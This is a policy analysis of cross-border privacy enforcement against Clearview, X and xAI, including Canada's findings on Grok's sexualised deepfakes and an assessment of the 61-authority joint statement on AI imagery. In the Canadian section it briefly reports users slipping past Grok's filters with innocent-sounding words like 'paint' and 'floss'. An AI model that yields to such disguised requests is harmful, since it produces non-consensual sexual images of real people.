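The ICO and the Australian authority began investigating Clearview jointly in July 2020 but reached separate decisions. The ICO fined Clearview and ordered it to delete UK residents' data, although the company had no UK office. Its only UK clients had run 721 searches during trials between June 2019 and March 2020, according to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

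In October 2023, nearly a year after the hearing, a lower tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in the UK, but held that the law did not cover a service for foreign police and security agencies.

The ICO appealed and won in October 2025. The Upper Tribunal held that a private company does not fall outside UK law merely because its clients are foreign governments. It also held that a company can be monitoring people's behaviour when its software collects and sorts their pictures for later use, even if no employee looks at them. The law also covers a company whose data processing is related to monitoring by its clients.

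The decision is binding and will guide similar cases, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). This could help the ICO act against other foreign companies that scrape pictures, including for AI. But Clearview received permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026.

*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the company's arguments, but only as its opponent, Privacy International, summarised them. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone, disputes that its work is sufficiently related to its clients' monitoring, and maintains that services to foreign state clients are exempt. It also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

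After more than six years, the ICO and Clearview are still arguing about jurisdiction. No judgment had appeared by early December. If the ICO wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which must decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was justified.

### Ignoring the fines in the EU

Clearview fought in the British and Canadian courts but largely ignored the EU authorities. Four of them fined it and have demanded about €96 million in total, including an extra French penalty, but there is no public sign that the company has paid any of it. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview said it had no office or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

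Some authorities have tried to reach Clearview through its users and directors. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands not to use the service and said it would look into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

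Australia's authority stopped pursuing Clearview in August 2024, when Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind decided not to spend more resources on a company that already faced regulators elsewhere and an American class action. A tribunal had largely upheld the authority's earlier decision, but the authority had no confirmation that Clearview had destroyed the pictures.

### Did the Clearview cases achieve anything?

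The working group's co-chairs told Jahangir that the cases had "notable compliance impacts", and cited Clearview's exit from Canada and the UK court proceedings. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum called the same cases "a cautionary tale" and said they show that enforcement is "virtually impossible without the support of local authorities" in the company's own country.

Clearview's exit from Canada supports the co-chairs' view. The company left during the investigation, and the Court of Appeal for British Columbia thought the timing suggested that the investigation was the reason. Canadian police lost access to the service, a substantial change. The UK proceedings are weaker evidence, because Clearview is appealing against the order and has not complied with it. They have clarified the law for future cases, which helps the regulator but has not changed the company's conduct.

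Zanfir-Fortuna's points about the fines and the pictures are better supported. Clearview kept collecting images of faces after authorities on three continents told it to stop. In *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), a Czech article on Clearview and its competitor PimEyes, Vlačihová describes Clearview as a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and says the test is going badly so far.

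Authorities seem to have been better at keeping Clearview out of their markets than at changing what it does on its servers in the United States. The Illinois measures suggest that the obstacle wasn't only technical. They may have been imperfect, and it can be hard to tell where someone in a photograph lives, but the company was evidently more willing to try when an American court could hold it to the result.

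An AI image company that depends on users abroad has more to lose by leaving a country than Clearview did. It would give up the subscriptions and advertising it sells there, whereas Clearview could leave Canada and still collect Canadian faces for its other clients.

### The EU's binding system

Clearview was also unusual in having no EU establishment. Zanfir-Fortuna told Jahangir that most big AI developers have one, and the EU has a compulsory procedure for cases against them.

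A company deals mainly with the lead authority, which is the privacy regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. X runs its European business through X Internet Unlimited Company in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads cases against it, including the inquiry into Grok. An Italian can still complain to the Italian authority about a picture on X, but that authority would normally pass a cross-border case to Ireland and take part as a "concerned" authority.

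The procedure then works like this:

1. The lead authority investigates and shares the relevant information with the concerned authorities. If it asks one of them for help, that authority has to respond within a month.
2. It sends them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object with reasons.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB, which normally settles it by a two-thirds majority.
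4. The lead authority must adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's ruling, normally within a month.

The other authorities can change the result considerably. For example, the Irish authority proposed suspending Facebook's data transfers to the United States without imposing a fine. Some of its counterparts objected, the EDPB sided with them, and the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023.

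In an emergency, a national authority can also act alone and adopt measures for its own territory for up to three months. Otherwise, it has to wait for the lead authority, which is a problem when that authority is slow. An EU regulation adopted in 2025 generally gives authorities 15 months to prepare a draft decision, with extensions for complex cases, but it applies only from April 2027.

The EU's system of lead authorities didn't apply to Clearview because the company had no main establishment in the EU. Each national authority had to act separately, and several did. The UK has been outside that system since Brexit, which is one reason the ICO is running its own investigations of X and xAI.

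A binding decision can still take years to have its full effect. In November 2026, Google went to the Irish High Court to challenge a €403 million fine over its use of location data (O’Loughlin, 2026, *Google launches challenge to €403m data protection fine in High Court*). The Irish authority fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to China unless it made the transfers lawful. In June 2026, the authority was reconsidering that ban (The Irish Times, 2026, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). Under Irish law, the authority can't collect a fine until a court has confirmed it or the company's appeal has failed.

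Unlike Clearview, though, these companies have offices, employees and revenue in Europe, so they have a strong reason to go to court rather than ignore the authority. If Google loses, Irish courts can make it pay.

The 61 signatories of the joint statement have no comparable procedure. Hong Kong's authority can't require Ireland's to open a case or respond within a month, and if the two disagree about what counts as a robust safeguard, no one can settle the matter. Zanfir-Fortuna makes the same distinction, but she told Jahangir that authorities have shown voluntary cooperation can work, even when each then takes its own enforcement action.

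### What authorities can share

Authorities that cooperate voluntarily need to share information, but they can't simply send their case files abroad. Companies give investigators trade secrets, descriptions of security weaknesses and internal messages, which the law usually requires the authority's staff to keep confidential. In the UK, an ICO employee who discloses such material without lawful authority commits a crime.

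Files also contain personal data, such as complainants' names, and EU rules on sending personal data to other countries apply to the authorities themselves. Sharing files is particularly difficult in imagery cases because the evidence may include the pictures the victim wants removed. Sending pictures of children could itself be a crime. An authority will often do better to share its analysis, such as which kinds of request got past a company's filters, without the pictures or names.

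Authorities have two main tools for sharing confidential information, memoranda of understanding and legal gateways. A memorandum sets out what two authorities intend to exchange, for which purposes and with what protection. It usually has no legal force and can't override a duty of confidentiality. To share information covered by such a duty, an authority needs a legal gateway, which is a provision in national law that permits the disclosure. Canada's federal privacy law, for example, allows the commissioner to give information to a foreign counterpart under a written arrangement that limits how the counterpart may use it and requires the counterpart to keep it confidential. The co-chairs told Jahangir that many authorities have explicit provisions like this.

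Authorities that have no legal power to share confidential information with each other can still compare methods, discuss published findings and coordinate their timing. Each can ask the company for the same documents under its own law, or the company can agree to let them share its answers. Companies sometimes prefer sharing because it saves them from explaining the same system several times.

A joint investigation is the closest form of cooperation. The authorities divide the work and examine the evidence together, but each applies its own law and makes its own decision. The Canadian and British authorities investigated the American genetic testing company 23andMe this way.

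Between April and September 2023, attackers used passwords stolen from other websites to get into 23andMe customers' accounts. They obtained information about almost seven million people, including about 320,000 in Canada and 155,592 in the UK. The working group had issued its guidance on this kind of attack ten months before the attack began. The two authorities announced their investigation in June 2024 and reported a year later that the company had not required a second proof of identity at login and had missed signs of the attack.

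The ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million. The Canadian commissioner reached similar conclusions but had no power to fine the company. By the end of 2024, 23andMe had improved its security enough to satisfy the ICO. The investigation probably contributed to this, although the breach and the lawsuits that followed were also strong reasons to act. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2025, before the ICO set the final fine.

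The joint case against 23andMe took about a year, compared with more than six for the ICO's case against Clearview. 23andMe had sold its tests to people in both countries, which made jurisdiction much simpler. Joint work can produce better evidence and save time, but it doesn't give either authority any power over a company that refuses to cooperate.

### The gap in the United States

The lack of support from local authorities is a practical problem because many companies that make AI image tools are American. US federal privacy laws cover only particular fields, such as medical records and young children's data online. Conduct that breaks the GDPR may therefore be legal in the company's home state, leaving local regulators no grounds to act.

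American courts are also unlikely to enforce the fines. Many states have adopted a model law that lets a creditor enforce a foreign court's money judgment, but it excludes fines and other penalties. The Dutch authority therefore can't use it to collect €30.5 million from Clearview's American bank accounts, though a Dutch company might use it to collect an unpaid invoice after winning in court.

The Federal Trade Commission is the closest thing to a federal privacy regulator. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as advertising a safeguard that doesn't exist. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence under this power, but it can negotiate a binding order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2021, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built with users' pictures.

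The Commission can also help authorities abroad. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 allows it to share confidential files with foreign agencies and gather evidence for them if the conduct they are investigating resembles something that American law prohibits. The Commission has benefited from such cooperation too. In 2016, after working with the Canadian and Australian privacy authorities on a data breach at the dating site Ashley Madison, it obtained a settlement under which the site's Canadian owner paid about $1.6 million.

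The Commission has a more specific law for non-consensual intimate imagery. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty the Commission enforces. The act gives victims in the United States a clearer deadline than the joint statement does, but its removal rule applies only after an image is published.

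States fill some of the gap. About twenty have general privacy laws, enforced mostly by their attorneys general. Illinois has a law on biometric data, such as face scans, that allows individuals to sue. In 2022, Clearview settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide. This arguably restricted its business more than any of the foreign fines did.

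Private lawsuits also have limits. In a separate class action, Clearview agreed to give the people in its database a stake in the company's future value instead of cash. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, partly because it suspected the terms mainly protected the lawyers' chance of a large payment (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn’t represent everyone involved, judges say*). The court called the benefits for some of the people affected "meager" (Law360, *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*).

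American regulators may also be reluctant to help enforce foreign rules. In August 2025, the Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned large technology companies that they could break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or security to satisfy a foreign government. Ferguson was concerned mainly with encryption and online speech. Foreign authorities may get more support in cases involving non-consensual intimate imagery, since Congress has passed a law against it.

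## What happened after the statement?

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the signatories had followed up the AI imagery statement as a group, whether by meeting with the makers of image tools, holding a closed session on the subject, or issuing a second text or a progress report. Individual authorities continued their own cases against X and xAI, and in June Canada's privacy commissioner published detailed findings against both companies.

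### Follow-up by the signatories

Nine months after the imagery statement, no public follow-up is visible that compares with the data scraping project. By a similar stage of that project, three of the authorities had discussed it in public with an industry alliance. The working group may have done more in private, since its sessions are confidential. A second text could also still follow, because the second data scraping statement came out fourteen months after the first.

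The contents page of the Global Privacy Assembly's *GPA Newsletter June* (2026) lists a profile of Jersey's commissioner, an interview about data breaches, four new members and the coming conference, but no item on AI imagery.

The November conference in Brussels was the obvious occasion for an update. The IAPP agenda set aside an afternoon for working groups, but what the enforcement group discussed then is not public.

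CNIL, the French authority, listed the members' resolutions on 3 December in *AI and Education*. They cover AI in education, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks for a user), privacy-enhancing technologies, data protection in the fight against money laundering and terrorist financing, and the exchange of best practice. None has AI imagery in its title. The education resolution has eleven principles and six commitments by the authorities, including promoting the text at home, following it up with international organisations and sharing knowledge. In the imagery statement, the signatories had promised only that they "aim to share information".

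Guernsey Press mentioned deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered pictures, videos or sound) in the opening line of its article on the conference, as one of the subjects on which the Guernsey office was helping to shape a global response. The rest of the article describes two panels that the office led, one on protecting children from online harm and one on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI, but doesn't mention the statement. The office is the working group's secretariat and helped to coordinate the statement, so it would have had good reason to publicise any follow-up.

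### Canada's case against X and xAI

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published its findings on X and xAI on 11 June 2026. It combined the two cases in a single report because it considered the matter urgent, and it looked only at sexualised deepfakes.

X and xAI are American companies, but both sell subscriptions in Canada. X told the office that it had about 8.8 million daily users there from whom it could earn money, and xAI reported about 1.3 million. The office concluded that the companies had a real and substantial connection to Canada, which gave it jurisdiction even without a physical presence there. The findings record no objection to this from either company, whereas Clearview litigated the issue for years.

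The office then asked two questions:

1. Did the companies have valid consent to collect, use and disclose people's personal information to make sexualised deepfakes?
2. Would a reasonable person consider it appropriate to use personal information for an image service that can produce them?

The answer to both was no.

### Why a fake picture is personal information

The office held that a deepfake counts as personal information if it appears to be about a specific person, even when what it shows never happened. A false picture of someone, like a false statement, is still about that person. Without this interpretation, a company could argue that the body in the picture was invented and so belonged to nobody.

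The office next considered what sort of consent the law required. Companies can sometimes rely on implied consent, but the office's guidelines generally require express consent if the information is sensitive, if people wouldn't expect the use, or if the use creates a real risk of significant harm. All three conditions applied here. Sexualised pictures are sensitive whether or not they are genuine. Somebody who posts a holiday photograph for friends doesn't expect a stranger to use an AI tool to undress the people in it, and the person pictured may not be the one who posted it. The possible harm includes blackmail, bullying and losing a job.

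X and xAI acknowledged that they had no process for getting consent from the people in the pictures, but argued that they didn't need one.

### Who is responsible for the picture

X and xAI maintained that their users bear primary responsibility. X said that any use of personal information to make a picture with the @Grok account "is initiated and determined by the user", and xAI took the same view of the person who types the request. Both companies also argued that the law did not require them to obtain consent, because people use these tools for personal and artistic purposes.

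The office replied that the companies' privacy policies describe how they collect what users write, upload and post. X and xAI developed the tool, host it and offer it as part of a business. A user supplies the photograph and the request, but the companies collect both and make it possible to turn them into a sexualised picture. The office therefore held the companies accountable for the content and responsible for ensuring that valid consent existed.

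This is one authority's view, not a court ruling, and it goes further than the joint statement, which leaves the division of responsibility open. The reasoning also depends on the companies running the service themselves. It would be harder to apply to a developer who publishes a model for people to run on their own computers, because that developer never receives the photograph or the request.

### Whether the tool was appropriate

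On the second question, the office accepted that both companies had a legitimate business interest in offering an image generator, but not in offering a tool that produces sexualised deepfakes of real people without their consent. It considered the sensitivity of the information, the business need, whether less intrusive methods were available, and how the benefits compared with the loss of privacy. It mainly criticised the companies for not building in strong safeguards before launch, which could probably have prevented the pictures at a similar cost.

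The most revealing evidence is in the companies' privacy impact assessments, which identify a product's risks. X had assessed the image model that Grok used from December 2024. xAI replaced that model with a more capable one, Grok Imagine, in July 2025, but X did not update the assessment until March 2026, more than two months after the scandal began.

xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, on the grounds that the account was only another way to reach existing services. The office disagreed, because @Grok posts its pictures where anyone in the thread can see them. xAI had foreseen that someone might use Grok for sexual exploitation or blackmail. Its precautions included limiting how many requests people could make without logging in, and it rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. It had not considered that large numbers of ordinary account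 holders might do it at once.

The filters were also easy to get around. The companies told the office that "adversarial users" had used innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss" in their requests to @Grok.

In its updated assessment, X presented the December episode as evidence that its incident procedure worked. The office called the response insufficient and too slow because the first technical restrictions came more than ten days after the companies started the procedure. X said its measures had cut violations by Grok by about half, but did not give the baseline. AI Forensics had found a larger drop in January, though it counted pictures of people in minimal clothing rather than breaches of X's rules. xAI gave the office no figures on whether its measures had worked in the separate app and website.

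The office conceded that checking the consent of everyone in a picture may be impractical on a general social network or a free chatbot. It didn't accept this as an excuse, because the companies had chosen to release the tool in that form. If they couldn't check consent, they had to stop the tool from making such pictures.

### What Canada asked for and what it got

| Recommendation | Response |
|---|---|
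| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that the safeguards are sufficient | Refused |
| Within six months, set up a formal process for anticipating privacy problems in image tools and other new products | Accepted; the companies said they already had such processes and were refining them |
| Provide a yearly audit of the safeguards by an independent third party, with statistics, until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
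| Within six months, document regular checks for deepfakes that get past the safeguards | Accepted |
| Within three months, report progress on clearer warnings to users and on better reporting and risk assessment | Accepted |

The companies disagreed with the findings and said their recent measures made a suspension unwarranted. xAI had improved its detection of pictures of minors and of requests to remove or alter clothing. It had stopped people without a paid subscription from making pictures or videos in the Imagine section of its app and website, and limited what they could make in the chat section. It was also searching social media for pictures that broke its rules, and testing a system that takes more account of a request's context.

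The office found these measures encouraging but unproven, noting that the companies had said only that the measures "will improve" detection and that xAI "aims to improve" prevention. It therefore classed the matter as "well-founded" and not resolved, meaning that the companies had broken the law and had not yet shown that they had fixed the problem.

The commissioner couldn't order the suspension or fine the companies for refusing it. Dufresne used the case to argue for both powers in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), a news release that the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published with the findings. The release lists the companies' commitments but doesn't mention the suspension or their refusal.

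The companies also promised quarterly reports, with statistics and supporting evidence, on their safeguards, how well they remove content and handle complaints, and their progress on the other recommendations. If the periods run from publication, the first report was due around 11 September 2026 and the second around 11 December, when the two six-month deadlines also expire. The reports go to the commissioner's office, and neither the findings nor the news release includes a commitment to publish them, so outsiders can judge the results only if the office or the companies release the reports.

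The office's criticism of the earlier figures suggests that a convincing report would need to give, for each of the three ways to use Grok, the number of sexualised requests people made, the number that got through and how these numbers changed over time. A percentage without a starting figure would have the same problem as X's claim that violations had fallen by half.

### The other privacy cases

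By 26 February, investigations were under way in at least eight countries, according to Jahangir. Besides Canada's, the privacy authorities of the UK, Ireland, Brazil, South Korea, Italy and Hong Kong had acted before the statement. The last documented steps by those six on the Grok pictures date from January and February, and none was a final decision. Some of the cases may have progressed since, but Canada's findings are the only documented result from a signatory's Grok case after the statement.

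The British and Irish authorities obtained changes from AI companies later in the year, but on other subjects. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported in October that ten AI developers had changed their data practices, according to the ICO, separately from the Grok investigations. The ICO turned next to AI agents, and its official Richard Nevinson warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

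Ireland's authority contacted X again in November about Grok Bot, X's AI agent. It asked X to stop training AI models on information about other people gathered through the bot, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO report summarised in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several global technology companies had committed not to train AI models on data that agents extract from private messages. The companies, which it did not name, had planned to do so until talks over the previous few weeks. Some also made commitments about sensitive data, such as health information. The Commission said it would take further action if necessary.

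These commitments do not concern sexualised pictures, but they are a useful comparison with the joint statement. The Irish authority, which leads EU cases against the companies concerned, told them that a specific practice broke the GDPR. It could fine them if they went ahead, and it got an answer within weeks. Some of the companies had only planned the practice, so they had less to give up than a company that has to withdraw a popular feature. The inquiry into the Grok pictures is a slower kind of case, because the authority has to establish what X did and whether it was lawful.

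### What the online safety regulators obtained

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, has been investigating X in parallel with the ICO. On 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions on @Grok but kept the case open to find out what had gone wrong.

Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained the limits of the Online Safety Act for AI chatbots, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) records Ofcom's decision that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. The ICO opened investigations of both companies the same day. British data protection law thus allowed the ICO to investigate the tool's developer when the Online Safety Act covered only the platform.

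Ofcom's researchers were also to test the service directly in February and March, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's control to examine how X and Grok behaved, according to Digital Policy Alert. This kind of testing can provide evidence about the safeguards that the Canadian office lacked, because it doesn't rely on the companies or on samples of public posts.

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, reports the latest developments. Ofcom had found that people could view pornography on X through some accounts without proving they were adults. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them. It is concentrating on illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child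 sexual abuse material. It had not issued provisional findings and planned another update before the end of the year.

The change to the age checks is a real result, but Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the case. X's public commitments to Ofcom in May also covered a different subject, illegal hate and terrorist content. Ofcom has stronger sanctions available than the Canadian commissioner. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

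The European Commission's documented steps on Grok all date from January, before the joint statement.

### The events in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | X starts its crisis procedure |
| 5–12 January 2026 | Ofcom contacts X and opens a case; Italy issues a warning; Indonesia and Malaysia restrict Grok |
| 8–14 January | X and xAI introduce their main technical restrictions |
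| 15 January | Canada opens its cases; Hong Kong says it is contacting the organisation behind Grok |
| 20 January – 11 February | Brazil makes recommendations to X, then issues orders |
| 3 February | The ICO opens formal investigations of X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ireland announces its inquiry; Ofcom announces its tests of X and Grok |
| **23 February** | **61 authorities publish the joint statement** |
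| March | X updates its privacy assessment to cover Grok Imagine and tells Canada that violations have halved |
| 11 June | Canada publishes its findings; the companies refuse to suspend the tool but promise reports and audits |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its case after X fixes its age checks |
| November | X suspends the use of Grok Bot data for training at Ireland's request |
| 16–19 November | The Assembly and the IAPP meet in Brussels |
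| 4 December | Ireland announces commitments on private messages from several companies |

### Did the statement make a difference?

The statement came too late to influence the January restrictions, but it could in principle have contributed to what the companies did afterwards. Three of their later changes concern the pictures: X's new privacy assessment in March, xAI's extra safeguards and the promises to Canada.

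The privacy assessment is the most interesting candidate for an effect of the statement, because it followed within weeks and the signatories had called for safeguards "from the outset". But X was answering questions from Canada's commissioner that month, and Ireland had just begun to examine whether X had assessed the risks beforehand. Either investigation gave X a more direct reason to update its paperwork. The companies described xAI's extra safeguards in their reply to Canada's preliminary findings, and made the promises in response to its recommendations. Canada had opened those cases more than five weeks before the statement.

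The documents from the later cases don't credit the statement either. Neither the body of the Canadian findings nor the news release mentions it, although Canada's office co-chairs the working group and signed the statement. Ofcom's October update and the Irish announcement in December also don't mention it, but Ofcom didn't sign the statement and the Irish announcement is about another subject, so only the Canadian omission is very informative.

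Timing may explain the omission. The commissioner had to decide whether the companies had broken Canadian law, mostly through conduct in December and January, and a text published in late February could hardly be the standard for judging that conduct. But the findings do cite a joint resolution on the best interests of young people, which the office had also signed, to support the point that young people's information is particularly sensitive. The office could have cited the imagery statement in the same way, at least to support its recommendations.

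There is little sign that the authorities pooled evidence. The Canadian office says its sources included the companies' written answers and publicly available material. It relied on public press reports and non-profit studies for the scale of the problem. Nothing in the body of the findings comes from the British, Irish or Brazilian authorities, although all three had open cases about the same pictures. The authorities may have shared information confidentially. Italy's authority said in January that it was working with Ireland's, but those two already cooperate under the GDPR and didn't need a joint statement to do so.

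The remedies do resemble one another. Canada's recommendations and the companies' promises overlap with all four of the statement's principles:

- For safeguards, the companies must provide outside audits with statistics.
- For transparency, xAI is to report progress on prominent warnings to users.
- For removal, the quarterly reports must show how well the companies take content down and deal with complaints.
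- For children, xAI says it has improved its detection of pictures of minors.

Like the Brazilian authorities, Canada wants regular evidence that the safeguards work. But Brazil made its demands before the statement, after its own checks contradicted X's assurances, and Canada had a similar experience with X's claim about halving violations. Regulators in the two countries may well have asked for proof without coordinating, because X had given both of them unconvincing answers.

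The cases may even have influenced the statement. Canada, Hong Kong and others were already looking into Grok when the working group prepared the text, so the principles may reflect what those offices had begun to ask the companies. If so, the statement and Canada's recommendations would be similar because the same people worked on both, not because one caused the other.

On this evidence, the statement made no detectable difference to X and xAI. A small effect would be hard to detect there because so many regulators were already putting pressure on both companies. It would be easier to see at a company that nobody was investigating, for example if the maker of a photo app tightened its filters or opened a removal form in the spring of 2026 and gave the statement as a reason. Finding out how common that was would require information on what such companies were doing before and after 23 February,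 and the signatories did not ask them for it.

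## How could a statement without legal force change what companies do?

The joint statement could influence companies that no regulator is investigating in at least five ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

### Notice

A company facing a privacy case may argue that nobody knew how the law applied to a new technology. That argument is no longer very convincing from the maker of an image tool, because 61 authorities have publicly stated that AI image systems must comply with existing privacy law. This could affect the size of a fine. Under the GDPR, an authority setting a fine must consider whether the company broke the law deliberately or negligently, and a company that ignored a public warning may look more negligent.

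The warning has at least reached some of the lawyers who advise companies. The Irish law firm Matheson described it as the "united position of 61 DPAs" (data protection authorities) in *Global DPAs issue Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery*.

It is less clear what the statement puts companies on notice of. A company can accept that the law applies and still argue that its filters were "robust", or that the user is responsible for the picture, as X and xAI did in Canada. A single authority can give clearer notice by sending a letter about a particular product.

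Cases about conduct after 23 February 2026 will best show whether the statement worked as notice to companies, since Canada's findings mostly concern earlier events. It will have done so if an authority cites it as a reason for finding a company negligent. If authorities decide several such cases without mentioning it, the statement probably added little to the laws, which companies are already supposed to know.

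### One standard in place of dozens

Companies usually offer the same image tool in many countries, and building one set of safeguards is cheaper than building dozens. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner, Ada Chung, said the signatories had set out "fundamental international principles", according to the PCPD. The ICO said joint initiatives like this "help provide regulatory certainty".

Companies sometimes apply one standard in every country. The political scientists Bennett and Raab wrote in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"* (2018) that the spread of privacy laws had forced some global companies to follow the strictest rules everywhere, normally the EU's. But those rules, unlike the joint statement, were binding, and they were much more detailed than its four principles.

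Even regulators with very similar laws differ in the detail of their guidance. British data protection law is derived from the GDPR, yet the lawyer Alex Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, found that British and EU guidance for developers of generative AI differs in practical detail, documentation requirements and the treatment of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. In draft guidelines on web scraping, for example, the EDPB accepts that the usual ban may not apply to a developer who collects sensitive data unintentionally. The collection must also resemble what a search engine does and have been hard to predict, and the developer must take steps to stop the data from spreading. Engineers and lawyers can apply conditions like these, but the joint statement contains nothing comparable.

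The 2026 statement also isn't the only one regulators have issued jointly. In September 2025, 20 authorities signed a different joint statement in Seoul, on data governance and privacy-protecting AI (Chung, 2026, *Strong privacy safeguards are vital for safe AI use*). A company that wants to know what regulators jointly expect already has several documents to read.

If a company applied the same filters and removal process worldwide and said it was following the four principles, that would be good evidence for this mechanism. In January, before the statement, X instead promised to block certain pictures in places where they are illegal. Companies that continue to adjust their tools country by country are responding to individual laws, not to a common standard.

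### Support for small authorities

An office with a handful of investigators can't easily take on a foreign AI company. For the European Data Protection Board, Helena Kastlová analysed a survey of 18 authorities in Europe and in countries whose privacy laws the EU considers adequate. Half reported at most one case in the previous five years in which they had formally cooperated on enforcement with an authority outside Europe's common system. Five mentioned a lack of staff or other resources.

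Signing a statement takes much less work than an investigation. It gives a small office a text to cite and may make others more likely to listen to the office. The political scientist Colin Bennett (2015) observed in *GPEN* that authorities tend to attract more attention when several speak about an issue than when one does.

Attention is still a weak substitute for legal power, and small authorities have sometimes found ways to share legal power instead. Guernsey's small office, for example, joined the UK's far larger regulator and others to investigate a cyber incident at the trade union Prospect. The union has more than 160,000 members, but only about 3,000 of the people affected live in Guernsey and its neighbouring islands, according to the ODPA's *Joint investigation launched into Prospect breach*.

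An authority with weak powers can also pass a case to a stronger one. Colin Bennett describes how Canada's commissioner investigated Accusearch, an American data broker. The US Federal Trade Commission then took up the case, and an American court ruled against the company. This worked because the FTC, the company's home regulator, was willing to act.

Showing that the imagery statement helped a small authority would require a case in which the authority cited it in a letter to a company and the company then changed something. These letters are usually private, but the working group already asks its members for cases to put on its map and could also ask whether they have used the statement. If most small signatories said no, this mechanism would look doubtful.

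### Quicker copying of guidance

When one authority has written good advice, others can adapt it instead of starting from nothing. The working group's co-chairs gave Jahangir an example from the Grok episode, which they called "an illustration of the power of partnership in action".

On 15 January 2026, Hong Kong's authority announced that it was contacting the organisation behind Grok, and included tips for users of AI chatbots (PCPD, 2026). The tips helped to inspire ODPA's *Crown Dependency Data Protection Advisory*, which Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man issued jointly. Crown Dependencies are self-governing islands that belong to the British Crown but not to the UK. Jersey's copy, JOIC's *Crown Dependency Data Protection Advisory* (2026), is dated 23 February, so the adaptation took less than six weeks.

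| Subject | Hong Kong's advice | The islands' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Using other people's pictures | Get their express and voluntary consent first | Tell them what you plan and see if they are happy with it |
| Sharing information with AI tools | Don't do it arbitrarily; read the privacy policy and terms of use | Share as little as possible, especially pictures of children; take care if it's unclear how long a tool keeps data |
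| Trusting the results | Beware of illegal, inaccurate or biased content | Check against trusted sources |
| Sexual images of children | Never generate them | Making them is a crime, with or without AI |
| Removal and legal rights | Not among the tips | Ask the platform to remove harmful content, or raise it with the authority |
| Talking to children | Separate toolkit for schools and parents | Explain the risks and their rights to them |

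"Helped inspire" seems a fair description, because the two texts share several ideas but hardly any wording. The islands' advice on consent is less firm than Hong Kong's, and the islands added a good deal about privacy settings and legal rights.

The example is weak evidence that the joint statement had an effect, though. The islands published their advisory on the same day as the statement, so the statement can't have inspired it. Contact between the offices is a better explanation, since Hong Kong and Guernsey co-chair the working group. It is also impossible to tell whether the islands would have taken longer without Hong Kong's tips.

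Both advisories are for the public. The islands' authorities say that the organisations that design and use the systems are responsible for complying with the law, but all their practical steps are for individuals, so a company could leave its image tool unchanged without contradicting any of them.

Copying would affect companies more if authorities borrowed each other's rules for companies, such as a deadline for removing pictures or a method for testing filters. A reader could check whether national guidance published since February contains such rules taken from another signatory. If authorities have borrowed only tips for users, copying spreads good advice without putting much pressure on companies.

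### Reputation and investors

A company may also change a product because its users, advertisers or investors dislike what regulators say about it. Bennett and Raab describe a related process. When the major companies in an industry improve their privacy standards, companies that don't become more conspicuous, and governments come under pressure to restrict those companies' access to the market.

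Investors can use a statement more easily when the authorities name companies, as they did with Houseparty in 2020. An investor who reads the imagery statement learns that AI image tools carry some legal risk, but not which company is handling it badly. X and xAI also belong to SpaceX, whose investors may have bigger concerns than the images Grok generates.

Business customers may be a more promising source of pressure. A bank buying an image tool could include the four principles in its supplier questionnaire, and a supplier that couldn't answer might lose the contract. Investors could also ask about safeguards, or a company could list the statement among the risks it discloses to them. There is no public sign that any of this has happened.

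### What research on networks of regulators predicts

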